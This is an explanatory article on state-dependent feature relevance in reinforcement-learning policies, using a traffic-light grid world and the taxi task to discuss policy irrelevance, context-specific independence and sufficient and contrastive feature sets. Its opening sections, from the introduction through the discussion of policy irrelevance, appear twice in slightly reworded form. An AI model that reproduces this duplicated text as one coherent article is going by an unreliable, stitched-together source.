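# State-dependent feature relevance in reinforcement-learning policies: why the inputs a decision needs change across an episode

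## What does it mean for an input to matter to a decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Whatever the agent acts on is called its environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the field as a framework for making sequential decisions with limited information and consequences that may be delayed.

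Training produces a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. The policy takes in the same list of inputs at every step, but some of them may not matter at every step. A driver waiting at a red light needs to know that the light is red, but the distance to the next car makes no difference until the light changes. Relevance is state-dependent when an input can affect the right action, or the action a policy chooses, in some states but not in others.

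### A small traffic world

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, built a driving task that shows the effect with very few moving parts. A car has to reach a goal on a grid. Another vehicle drives ahead of it, and a traffic light stands on the way. At each step the car has two possible actions, to move forward or to stay where it is. The situation at one step is the state, and the agent observes it as six features, that is, six named quantities:

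- the car's own location
- the location of the goal
- the location of the other vehicle
- the other vehicle's current action
- the location of the traffic light
- the colour of the light

The other vehicle normally obeys the light and drives on whenever it can. The car loses 1 point at every step. It earns 10 points for crossing the light correctly and another 10 for reaching the goal. It loses 10 points for crashing or running a red light, and either one ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Episodes last at most 200 steps.

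The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, not at the next step alone. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the usual definition of the return from step $t$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here each $R$ is a reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because what happens next can depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, its average over possible futures. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state.

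With $\gamma = 1$, a car that crosses correctly and reaches the goal in 12 steps has a return of 10 + 10 − 12 = 8, while a car that never moves gets −200. At a red light, a car that waits $w$ steps and then needs $r$ more to reach the goal gets 20 − $w$ − $r$ from that point on. Running the light gets it about −10 in total. So waiting is better if $w + r$ is less than about 30.

Suppose the car is at the light, behind the other vehicle. If the light is red, the car should wait, wherever the other vehicle is and whatever it is doing. If the light is green, the car may go only if the vehicle ahead leaves it room, so the decision depends on both the colour and the other vehicle. One step from the goal, the colour has no bearing on the action. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the set of necessary features is "not constant throughout the episode".

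Their statement that the car at a red light needs only the light is slightly simplified. A red light is a reason to stop when the car is at the light but not when it is still ten cells away, so the decision also depends on the car's location. The theory of sufficient sets covers which features together are enough to determine an action.

### Does a good decision need the feature?

The question "Does the light matter here?" can be about the task, one trained policy in one state, or that policy's behaviour on average. People often treat these as the same question, but their answers can differ.

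Task relevance concerns the task alone: does a good decision in this state need the feature? Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, made the idea exact. Take a state $s$ and a feature, or a group of features, $Y$. Consider every state $s'$ that agrees with $s$ on everything except $Y$. Then $Y$ is "policy irrelevant" at $s$ if one single action $a$ is optimal in all of them:

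$$\text{there is an } a \text{ such that } Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a') \text{ for every such } s' \text{ and every action } a'.$$

A feature $Y$ is irrelevant at a state if an agent that could not see $Y$ could still act optimally there. If this holds at every state, $Y$ is irrelevant to the whole domain. A feature can be irrelevant in one state and relevant in another, as the other vehicle's location and action are at the red light and the green light respectively.

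Under this definition, features that are irrelevant one at a time cannot always be dropped together, as Jong and Stone mention in a footnote. If a feature that is always relevant is duplicated, each copy is irrelevant given the other, but the agent still needs one of them. The same problem occurs in the traffic world without any duplicate. Suppose the light is red and the other vehicle is standing still in the next cell. By the test above, the colour is irrelevant in this state, because even on green the car would have to wait to avoid a crash. The other vehicle is irrelevant too, because the car would have to wait at the red light anyway. But if both are hidden, the car can no longer tell whether to wait.

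Needing a feature to choose an action also differs from needing it to predict how well things will go. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a single-step task.

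## What does it mean for an input to matter to a decision?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) treats the field as a framework for making sequential decisions with limited information and possibly delayed consequences.

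Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. The rule is often a neural network. The policy takes in the same list of inputs at every step, but an input can affect the right action, or the action the policy chooses, in some states and not in others. This is called state-dependent relevance. For example, a driver waiting at a red light needs to know that the light is red, but the distance to the next car makes no difference until the light changes.

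### A small traffic world

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, built a driving task that shows the effect with very few moving parts. A car has to reach a goal on a grid. Another vehicle drives ahead of it, and a traffic light stands on the way. At each step the car has two possible actions, to move forward or to stay where it is. The situation at one step is the state, and the agent observes it as six features, that is, six named quantities:

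- the car's own location
- the location of the goal
- the location of the other vehicle
- the other vehicle's current action
- the location of the traffic light
- the colour of the light

The other vehicle normally obeys the light and drives on whenever it can. The car loses 1 point at every step. It earns 10 points for crossing the light correctly and another 10 for reaching the goal. It loses 10 points if it crashes or runs a red light, and either one ends the episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

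The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, and not only at the next step. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the usual definition of the return from step $t$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here each $R$ is a reward, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because what happens next can depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over the possible futures. The function $Q^*(s,a)$ gives the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest $Q^*$.

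With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the sum of the rewards. A car that crosses correctly and reaches the goal in 12 steps has a return of 10 + 10 − 12 = 8, while a car that never moves ends up with −200. If a car at a red light waits $w$ steps and then needs $r$ more to reach the goal, its return from that point on is 20 − $w$ − $r$. If it runs the light, its return from that point on is about −10. Waiting is therefore better as long as $w + r$ is less than about 30.

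When the car is at the light behind the other vehicle, it should wait if the light is red, wherever the other vehicle is and whatever it is doing. If the light is green, the decision also depends on the vehicle ahead, because the car may go only if that vehicle leaves it room. One step from the goal, the colour is irrelevant to the action. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that the set of necessary features is "not constant throughout the episode".

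The decision to stop at a red light depends on the car's location as well as the light, so the statement that the car needs only the light is a slight simplification. Red is a reason to stop when the car is at the light, but not when it is still ten cells away. The theory of sufficient sets deals with which features together are enough to determine an action.

### Does a good decision need the feature?

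The question "Does the light matter here?" can be about the task, about one trained policy in one state, or about that policy's average behaviour. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

Task relevance concerns the task alone: does a good decision in this state need the feature? Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, made the idea exact. Take a state $s$ and a feature, or a group of features, $Y$. Consider every state $s'$ that agrees with $s$ on everything except possibly $Y$. Then $Y$ is "policy irrelevant" at $s$ if one single action $a$ is optimal in all of them:

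$$Q^*(s',a) \ge Q^*(s',a') \quad \text{for every such } s' \text{ and every action } a'.$$

This means that an agent that could not see $Y$ could still act optimally in that state. If the same holds at every state, $Y$ is irrelevant to the whole domain. A feature can be irrelevant in one state and relevant in another. For example, the other vehicle's location and action are irrelevant at the red light but relevant at the green light.

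Under this definition, two features can each be irrelevant even though the agent needs at least one of them, so it is unsafe to test features one at a time and then drop all those found irrelevant. Jong and Stone mention this problem in a footnote. If someone duplicates a feature that is always relevant, each copy becomes irrelevant given the other. The same problem arises in the traffic world without duplication. Suppose the light is red and the other vehicle is standing still in the next cell. By the test above, the colour is irrelevant in this state, because the car would have to wait to avoid a crash even if the light were green. The other vehicle is also irrelevant, because the red light already forbids moving. But if the car observes neither, it cannot determine whether to wait.

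A feature can also help predict the return without helping to choose an action. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an example with a single step. The state consists of two numbers between −1 and 1, $S_1$ and $S_2$. The agent picks a number $a$ in the same range, and the reward is $100 \times S_2 + a \times S_1$. The best action is −1 when $S_1$ is negative and 1 otherwise. $S_2$ can raise or lower the reward by up to 100 points, but it does so equally for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. A method that scores features by their effect on expected return ranks $S_2$ first, although the optimal policy depends only on $S_1$. In the traffic world, the distance to the goal behaves like $S_2$ when the light is green and the road is clear. A longer drive lowers the return, but the car should still go.

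### Does this policy use it here?

Policy reliance is whether a trained policy's action in a given state depends on the feature, however good or bad the policy is. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines what it means for a feature to have no importance. A function $f$ does not depend on feature $j$ globally if some function $g$ of the other features gives the same output for every possible input. It does not depend on $j$ locally, at an input $x$, if this is true in some neighbourhood of $x$. Global independence implies local independence, but the reverse fails. Reliance is state-dependent when a policy is locally independent of a feature in some states but depends on it in others. On a grid, where features take discrete values, the natural local check is to change one feature, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the action changes.

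Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, ran this kind of check on agents trained on the taxi task, a standard exercise in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a small grid and drives to a destination. Their algorithm starts from one state, changes the features in unit steps, and queries the policy at each new state. It spreads outwards for as long as the action stays the same. The answer is exact because the algorithm queries the policy itself rather than a simplified model of it.

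In one state, the taxi was on the passenger's square and the fully trained policy chose to pick up. That choice held in only three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi one column over or the passenger to another stop changed the action. In a second state, where the taxi still had to drive to the passenger, the same policy chose to go south, and that choice held across a connected region of 125 states covering many combinations of passenger location and destination. These are two hand-picked states in a toy task, and some of the altered states may never occur in a real run. Still, they show that the policy's action depended much more strictly on the passenger's location in the first state than in the second.

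Task relevance and policy reliance differ most clearly when a policy has learned the wrong rule. Imagine a car that moves when the vehicle ahead moves and waits when it waits. As long as the other driver obeys the light, the copying car stops at red like any careful driver, and the problem doesn't show in its rewards. At a red light with the road clear, a good decision depends on the colour and can ignore the other vehicle's action, but the copying car's action depends only on what the other vehicle does. Gajcin and Dusparic trained such a policy on purpose, and it ran the red light when the vehicle ahead did.

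The mismatch can also be harmless. Beechey and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that follows road signs and turns right at a junction where the left and right routes to the destination are equally long. The policy relies on the sign to choose a direction, but the choice doesn't affect how far the vehicle travels. The sign is irrelevant at that junction by Jong and Stone's test, since always turning right would be optimal.

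### Does the policy use it on average?

Global importance gives each feature one score for the whole policy, usually an average over many states. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines an influential version for prediction models, called "model reliance". It is a model's expected loss (its average error) after scrambling one variable, divided by its expected loss before scrambling. A value of 2 means scrambling doubles the loss, and a value of 1 means the loss stays the same.

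For a policy, a simple counterpart is the share of steps at which changing the feature would change the action. If the colour of the light affects a sound policy's action at two steps of a 20-step episode, the score is 10 per cent. This average doesn't describe any single step, because at each step the action either depends on the colour or doesn't. If the light stays red longer and the car spends ten steps there instead of two, the episode has 28 steps. The score rises to 36 per cent even though the policy hasn't changed, because a global score depends on both what the policy does and how often each kind of state occurs.

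Correlation is another source of confusion. In ordinary traffic, the other vehicle's action is a good clue to the right action because both depend on the light, but the clue adds nothing once the car can see that the light is red. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish a feature's statistical association on its own from its association given all the other features, and distinguish both from whether a fitted function depends on the feature. They argue that researchers should not substitute importance methods for one another or benchmark them against each other unless the methods target the same notion. That seems right, especially for policies, where all three can also change from one step to the next.

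### Ways of asking about one decision

A local explanation accounts for a specific decision, for example by attributing the wait at this light to the light's colour. A global explanation describes the agent's overall behaviour, for example by ranking the six features by importance. *TREX* (2026) presents this division as common in research on explaining reinforcement learning.

Watching an agent is rarely enough to find out what its decision depends on. In normal traffic, the light and the vehicle ahead change together, so a careful driver who responds to the light and a car that copies the vehicle ahead behave the same way. An investigator can distinguish them with an intervention, which sets a feature to a chosen value regardless of what would normally cause it. For example, the investigator could make the vehicle ahead drive on while the light stays red. This cuts the links from the feature's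 causes but leaves the links to its effects intact.

A mask controls which features the policy can see. It is a list with one entry per feature, 0 for hidden and 1 for visible, so six features allow 64 masks. Gajcin and Dusparic multiply the state by the mask and give the network both the result and the mask, which lets the network distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero.

### The claim, and what would refute it

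Within a single episode, the features that a good decision needs change from state to state, and the features that a trained policy uses may change too. An explanation or repair that assumes one fixed set of important features will then be wrong about some decisions. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that earlier work on imitation learning, where an agent learns by copying an expert, assumed that the true causes of the expert's actions were the same throughout the episode.

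The thesis is false for any task in which every decision needs the same features. One example is a task that repeats the one-step choice between −1 and 1 a hundred times, with new values of $S_1$ and $S_2$ each time. Every decision needs $S_1$ and none needs $S_2$.

Finding one set of features that suffices for a whole task does not show that every decision needs all of them. The full set always suffices, and a smaller one often does. Gajcin and Dusparic contrast the traffic world with a taxi task to which they added a description of the passenger. The agent should ignore that feature in every state, so one fixed set suffices. But Jong and Stone found that in the original taxi task the destination matters only once the passenger is aboard.

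Senapati and Hanna (2026) make the best recent case for a fixed set of inputs in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*. They trained agents on 12 simulated movement tasks, adding 40 distracting inputs to each, some of them random noise and others computed from the agent's own actions. The agent learned a mask that gave each input a weight between 0 and 1 and stayed the same in every state. Averaged over the tasks, the mask sped up learning and did as well as or better than a rival method whose mask changes with the observation. A fixed mask may therefore be enough to discard inputs that never matter. But the distractors were designed to be useless at every step, and the experiment did not test whether the remaining inputs, the positions and speeds of the simulated body, all matter to every movement.

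## Why do the needed inputs change during an episode?

The inputs needed for a decision change during an episode for two reasons. First, the value of one input can make another irrelevant. For example, a red light can make the vehicle ahead irrelevant. Second, tasks have stages, and a fact that will matter at a later stage may not affect the current decision.

### When one input settles the action

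For example, a car that has reached the traffic light could follow the rule that it goes if and only if the light is green and the road ahead is clear. These two conditions give four cases.

| Light | Road ahead | Action | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Clear | Wait | The light alone |
| Green | Blocked | Wait | The road alone |
| Green | Clear | Go | Both together |
| Red | Blocked | Wait | Either one alone |

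Changing one input at a time confirms each row. If the light is red and the road is clear, blocking the road doesn't change the decision, but turning the light green does. If the light is red and the road is blocked, the car goes only if both inputs change.

The rule is the same in all four rows, but the inputs needed vary because the rule joins its conditions with "and". One failed condition is enough to rule out going, while going requires every condition to hold. The effect grows with the number of conditions. Suppose a rule has ten independent conditions that each hold half the time. Someone who checks them in order and stops at the first failure will check about two on average, but must check all ten before going.

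The table also refines Gajcin and Dusparic's account, in which a car at a green light needs information about both the light and the vehicle ahead. A car that has seen only the green light must still check the road, but once it finds the road blocked, the colour of the light no longer affects its action. The input the car must check next can therefore differ from the inputs that determine its action when all the values are known.

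Deciding from "the light alone" also requires the car to know that it is at the light, since a red light is no reason to stop when the car is further back. A policy therefore has to track location throughout the episode, although location doesn't change the action at every step. If the light is green and the road is clear, the car goes regardless of its location.

### Independence that holds only in some contexts

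Probability theory calls this pattern context-specific independence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it. Each variable also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The arrows can show that two variables are independent given a third, but only if they are independent for every value of the third.

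Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper first published in 1996, defined a form of independence that needs to hold for only one set of values. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be groups of variables, and let $c$, the context, be particular values of some further variables. Then $X$ and $Y$ are contextually independent given $Z$ and $c$ if

$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c) \quad \text{whenever } P(Y, Z, c) > 0.$$

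In words, once $Z$ and the context are known, learning $Y$ does not change the probabilities of $X$. In their example, $X$ has three yes-or-no parents, $U$, $V$ and $W$, so a full table has eight rows. When $U$ is true, the probability of $X$ is the same whatever $V$ and $W$ are, so the four rows where $U$ is true can be merged into one, leaving five. The car's action is independent of the road in the context "red" but not in the context "green".

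The condition at the end of the definition limits the comparison to combinations that occur. If the vehicle ahead always stops at red, a moving vehicle at a red light has probability zero. The vehicle's action is then irrelevant at red under the definition, even for a car that copies it. The definition of policy irrelevance that Jong and Stone use avoids this problem because it compares all states that agree on the remaining features, however rare they are.

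According to *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011), the notion of contextual independence first appeared in 1993 in work on influence diagrams, which represent decision problems. In the paper's example, the variable $A$ works like the car's location. When $A$ is true, $B$ is the only other variable that can affect the outcome, but $B$ has no effect when $A$ is false and $C$ is true.

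### Writing the pattern as a tree

Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues store each table as a tree. Each branching point tests one parent, and each leaf holds a set of probabilities. A variable is irrelevant in a context if it appears on no path that fits that context. A tree for the car could test the light first. Red leads to "wait", and green leads to a test of the road, which ends in "wait" or "go". The tree has three leaves where the table had four rows, and the red path doesn't test the road.

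Inspecting the paths never marks a relevant input as irrelevant, but it can fail to identify an irrelevant one. When the road is blocked, the car waits whatever the light shows, yet every path includes the light because the tree tests it first. If the tree tested the road first, the paths would show that the light is irrelevant when the road is blocked, but they would no longer show that the road is irrelevant when the light is red. Boutilier and colleagues prove that no test based only on the tree's shape, without the numbers in its leaves, can do better.

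Trees can represent decisions as well as probabilities. *Flexible Policy Construction by Information Refinement* (2013) builds policies as trees, and in its example the decision maker first considers the view from a window. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000) use trees to represent both the policy and the expected returns for sequences of decisions in factored problems, where a list of features describes each state. Each leaf stands for a group of states, so the algorithm computes one result per group instead of one per state.

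They report significant savings on some planning problems and identify classes of problems on which the technique performs poorly. Mixed results are expected because a tree saves space only if some features stop mattering in some contexts. For a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions, a full table has 1,024 rows, while a tree needs only 11 leaves if the rule is that all ten must hold, but all 1,024 if every condition matters in every case. In *Optimal and Approximate Stochastic Planning using Decision Diagrams*, Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues (2000) used diagrams in which branches can rejoin, which avoids repeating identical parts of a tree.

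### A task with stages

The taxi task shows how the relevant inputs can change as a job progresses. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008; first published in 2000) sets the task on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked squares. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up the passenger or put them down. It loses 1 point for every action, earns 20 for a successful delivery, and loses 10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down.

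The taxi can be on any of 25 squares, the passenger can be at one of four places or in the taxi, and there are four possible destinations, so there are 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. Dietterich calls the destination "completely irrelevant" while the taxi is fetching the passenger.

In his worked example, the taxi is one move from the passenger, and the destination is seven moves beyond that. Including the pick-up and put-down, the trip takes ten actions, so the return is 20 − 10 = 10. If the passenger's destination were the square where they are already waiting, the rules would still require a pick-up and a put-down, so the trip would take three actions and the return would be 17. Changing the destination changes the return by 7 points but doesn't change the best first action.

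This holds wherever the taxi starts. Before pick-up, the expected return from an action $a$ splits into two parts:

$$Q^*(s,a) = -K(s,a) + W(p,d).$$

$K(s,a)$ is the total penalty the taxi incurs in getting the passenger on board if its first action is $a$. $W(p,d)$ is the best return from then on, which depends only on the passenger's starting square $p$ and the destination $d$. Since $W$ is the same for every action, it cancels when the agent compares actions.

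After pick-up, the destination determines where to drive. The passenger's location now has the value "in the taxi", which indicates that the policy is in the delivery stage. A table listing the best action for every state has 500 rows. Removing the destination from the 400 rows before pick-up reduces them to 100. The 100 rows after pick-up remain because the destination matters there, so 200 rows are enough in total.

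Dietterich's own saving is larger because he also divided the task into subtasks, such as getting the passenger and navigating to a target. His method, MAXQ, stores estimates of expected return for each subtask, and these estimates can leave out the features that the subtask doesn't need.

| Method | Stored values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary table of expected returns, one per state and action | 3,000 |
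| MAXQ with all features in every subtask | 14,000 |
| MAXQ with irrelevant features left out | 632 |

Most of the reduction from 14,000 values comes from navigation, which needs 400 instead of 8,000. Once the taxi has a target square, neither the passenger's location nor the destination affects the route. What Dietterich calls a "funnel" reduces the total further. Wherever the taxi starts, it is on the passenger's square at pickup, so the return from that point on needs 16 values instead of 500. This reduction requires $\gamma = 1$. With a smaller $\gamma$, a longer drive to the passenger discounts the later reward more, so the starting square matters again.

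The 632 figure overstates how much information is unnecessary in the taxi task. The programmer supplied the subtasks, and navigation can omit the passenger's location and destination only because another subtask has already used one of them to set the target. The reduction from 500 rows to 200 doesn't depend on dividing the task into subtasks. Gajcin and Dusparic found the same difference between stages in a taxi task with an added passenger descriptor, where a policy that didn't use the destination still performed well at pick-up.

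Stages separate this cleanly only if earlier choices don't restrict later ones. Dietterich also describes a taxi with a fuel tank. Each move uses one unit of fuel, and running out before delivery incurs a 20-point penalty and ends the episode. For example, the taxi might be on a long straight road with seven units left, the passenger three squares to the east and the filling station two squares to the west. If the destination is three squares beyond the passenger, the trip takes six moves and the taxi should drive east at once. If it is seven squares beyond, the trip takes ten moves. The taxi would have four units left at pick-up, too few to reach the destination or return to the station five squares behind it, so it has to drive west and refuel first. The destination now affects the first action because the first stage determines how much fuel is left for the second.

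### The action can need less than the expected return

In the original taxi task, the destination affects the expected return before pick-up without affecting the action. Policy irrelevance, the condition that Jong and Stone use, requires only that one action be optimal whatever value the ignored feature takes. Value irrelevance is stricter. It requires the expected return of every action to stay the same. If $s'$ is any state that differs from $s$ only in the ignored feature, then

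$$Q^*(s',a) = Q^*(s,a) \quad \text{for every such } s' \text{ and every action } a.$$

If this equation holds, the best action at $s$ is also the best at every $s'$, so value irrelevance implies policy irrelevance. The converse is false, as the returns of 10 and 17 in the taxi example show.

In the taxi task, Dietterich argues, the amount of fuel should intuitively influence whether the taxi refuels, fetches a passenger or delivers one, but not how it drives to the target it has chosen. However, the expected return of any move depends on the fuel, since the move may use up the last of it. MAXQ therefore cannot leave fuel out of the inputs for navigation unless the programmer assigns the penalty for running out to the top-level task.

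The distinction matters most while an agent is still learning. Jong and Stone demonstrate this with two features, $X$ and $Y$, and two actions, here called A and B. The agent starts with $X = 0$ and makes two choices:

- At $X = 0$, A pays nothing and leads to a rich state, while B pays 1 and leads to a poor state.
- In the rich state, both actions pay 3.
- In the poor state, A pays nothing and B pays 1.

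Both later states have $X = 1$, and only $Y$ distinguishes them. The agent can act optimally without $Y$ by choosing A at $X = 0$ and B at $X = 1$, which earns 3 points. But an agent that *learns* without $Y$ treats the rich and poor states as one. Both first actions then seem to lead to the same state, so it chooses B for the immediate point and ends up with 2. Jong and Stone credit McCallum with observing, in a 1995 thesis, that the distinctions needed to express a good policy may not be enough to learn it.

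Their remedy is to ignore a feature only inside an "option", an action that can last for several steps. The part of the agent that chooses between options and ordinary actions still receives every feature, so it can learn to avoid an option that ignores too much. They found abstractions on the small taxi grid and reused them on 10-by-10 grids with random obstacles. Agents with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than those without. This supports the idea that knowing which features are irrelevant in which states helps an agent learn, at least when the new task closely resembles the old one.

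### Testing for irrelevance

With exact values of $Q^*$, we can easily check whether a feature is policy-irrelevant by listing the optimal actions in each of the states that differ only in that feature and seeing whether one action appears on every list. But learned values contain errors. In one training run on the two-choice example, the learned returns for the rich state were 3.00 and 2.60, although both true values are 3. If we treated these learned values as exact, $Y$ would look relevant.

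Jong and Stone therefore repeat the training and apply a statistical test. In the taxi task they trained 25 agents independently, each for about 75,000 steps. For every state $s'$ and every pair of actions, a Wilcoxon signed-ranks test measures how well the 25 results fit the hypothesis that $a$ is at least as good as $a'$. The result, $p_{s',a,a'}$, is close to 0 if the data contradict the hypothesis. They combine the results as follows:

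$$p = \max_a \; \min_{s'} \; \min_{a' \neq a} \; p_{s',a,a'}.$$

For each action, the two minimums find the lowest $p$, which comes from the comparison that counts most strongly against that action. The maximum then selects the action whose lowest $p$ is highest. If even this $p$ is below 0.05, they conclude that no single action is optimal in all the states and that the feature is relevant.

In one version of the taxi task, moves sometimes go sideways and the destination can change during the ride. With the passenger waiting at the red square, the test did not find the destination relevant at any of the 25 taxi positions, and the lowest $p$ was about 0.18. With the passenger on board, the test found it relevant at 21 positions, with $p$ close to 0. At the other four, in the bottom middle of the grid, driving north is optimal for every destination. So relevance can vary within a stage as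 well as between stages.

A high $p$ is only weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant, because it means only that the test found no evidence against irrelevance. With too few training runs, the test could miss a feature that matters. Jong and Stone report that $p$ was consistently orders of magnitude below their threshold when a feature was relevant, which is reassuring for tasks of this size. For cases where experience is hard to collect, they also offer a method that estimates the task's probabilities from limited data, solves many versions of the task that fit the estimate, and counts how often each action is best. This method needs less data but more computation.

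To avoid testing every state, they tested the states that a trained taxi visited on 20 trips and used a rule-learning program to generalise from them. Under one of the resulting rules, the destination is relevant only when the passenger is in the taxi. Another rule wrongly treated the taxi's north–south position as irrelevant in the rightmost column whenever the passenger was on board, because the best move there is usually west. But a passenger bound for the green square, in the upper right corner, needs the taxi to go north. In a later talk, Stone described the aim of this work as learning which features to ignore "(and when)". The faulty rule suggests that learning when to ignore a feature is harder than learning which features to ignore.

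### When relevance does not vary

In some policies every input matters in every state. A simple linear steering controller is an example. It measures the car's distance $d$ from the centre of the lane and its heading error $h$, and sets the steering to

$$u = -0.5\,d - 2\,h.$$

Increasing $d$ by 1 changes the steering by −0.5 whatever the current values are, even at $d = 0$, where the distance term contributes nothing to the sum. In any linear controller whose coefficients are all non-zero, changing any one input likewise changes the output by an amount that doesn't depend on the current values.

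A policy with yes-or-no inputs can also need every input in every state. When two switches control a staircase lamp, flipping either one always turns the lamp on or off. A decision tree for this rule needs all four leaves, because the position of one switch alone never determines whether the lamp is on.

Limiting the linear controller's steering to between −1 and 1 is a small change, but it is enough to make relevance vary. At $d = 4$ and $h = 0.5$, the formula gives −3, so the steering stops at −1. Reducing $d$ to 3 gives −2.5, and the steering stays at −1. Near the centre of the lane, the same reduction in $d$ would change the steering.

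## Which inputs are enough to fix a decision?

Changing one input at a time, as in the steering example, can miss inputs that matter. If the light is red and the road is blocked, this test misses both inputs, because either one is enough to make the car stop. A more careful approach is to look for a group of inputs whose current values guarantee the action, whatever values the other inputs take. Each state then has its own group, and a computer can prove that the group guarantees the action.

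### Sufficient, minimal and minimum sets

Let $\pi$ be a policy, so that $\pi(s)$ is the action it chooses in state $s$. A set of features $E$ is sufficient at $s$ if

$$\pi(s') = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } s' \text{ that agrees with } s \text{ on all the features in } E.$$

As long as the features in $E$ keep their current values, the action stays the same whatever values the other features take. Researchers in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check computer systems, also call such a set an abductive explanation.

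The full set of features is always sufficient, so only smaller sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient, and minimum if no sufficient set has fewer features. Every minimum set is minimal, but a minimal set can have more features than a minimum one.

*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between minimal and minimum sets with a toy network that has three yes-or-no inputs, all currently 1. Inputs 1 and 2 are sufficient together but not separately, so they form a minimal set. Input 3 is sufficient by itself, so it is the minimum set.

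The definition concerns the action the policy takes, good or bad, so it measures which inputs the policy relies on. If a car's policy is to copy the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's action is a sufficient set, even at a red light.

### Freeing one feature at a time

A simple greedy algorithm finds a minimal set:

1. Start with all the features in $E$.
2. Take one feature out of $E$, so that it can take any value.
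3. Check whether the action can now change. If it can, put the feature back. If it can't, leave the feature out for good.
4. Do the same for each remaining feature in turn.

One pass is enough. Freeing more features can only create more ways for the action to change, so a feature that had to be put back would have to be put back on a later pass too.

The car goes only if the light is green and the road is clear, so it waits when the light is red and the road is blocked. If the algorithm frees the light first, the car still waits whatever the colour, because the road is blocked, so the algorithm discards the light. When it then frees the road as well, the car could face a green light and a clear road, so the algorithm keeps the road. The answer is "the road". If the algorithm frees the road first, the answer is "the light". Both answers are correct and minimal, and the order of removal determines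 which one the algorithm finds. In either order, it never discards both inputs, because it tests each feature while those it has already discarded remain free.

The order in which inputs are freed can also affect the size of the resulting set. In the toy network, freeing input 3 first leaves inputs 1 and 2, while every other order leaves input 3 alone. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one instance may have several distinct abductive explanations. An explanation that the car waited because the road was blocked therefore doesn't show that the policy ignored the light.

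This ambiguity comes partly from having to choose whole features from a given list. In *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) study which histories of actions and observations a robot must tell apart to carry out a given plan. They prove that under mild assumptions the minimal internal system is unique.

### Proving that the action cannot change

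The taxi task has only 500 states, so a program can check step 3 by querying the policy at every altered state. That is impossible when the inputs are continuous, so researchers use a neural-network verifier instead. The verifier searches for an input that agrees with the current state on $E$ but leads to a different action, which would show that $E$ is insufficient. If it proves that no such input exists, $E$ is sufficient.

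Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a proof in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. Their network has three inputs between 0 and 1, with current values 0, 1 and 1. It scores two options at 15 and 46 and picks the higher one. To test the first input, we let it range from 0 to 1 and hold the others at 1. One unit inside the network computes twice the first input plus twice the second plus the third, so its value must lie between 3 and 5. Carrying ranges like this through to the output puts the first score between 15 and 22 and the second between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the choice can't change and the algorithm can drop the first input.

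If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because they may include scores that the network never produces. A quick method that keeps every feature it cannot prove unnecessary still returns a sufficient set, but perhaps not a minimal one.

### Inputs that can change the action

A set $C$ is contrastive if changing only the features in $C$ can change the action:

$$\pi(s') \neq \pi(s) \quad \text{for some } s' \text{ that agrees with } s \text{ on all the features outside } C.$$

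When the light is red and the road is blocked, the only contrastive set is the light and the road together. The toy network has two minimal contrastive sets, one with inputs 1 and 3 and the other with inputs 2 and 3.

Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from every contrastive set. Otherwise, all the features in some contrastive set would be free to vary, and the action could change. Conversely, any set that meets this condition is sufficient, so an algorithm can find a minimum sufficient set by listing the minimal contrastive sets and then finding the smallest group of features that includes at least one from each. In the toy network, that group is input 3, which appears in both contrastive sets.

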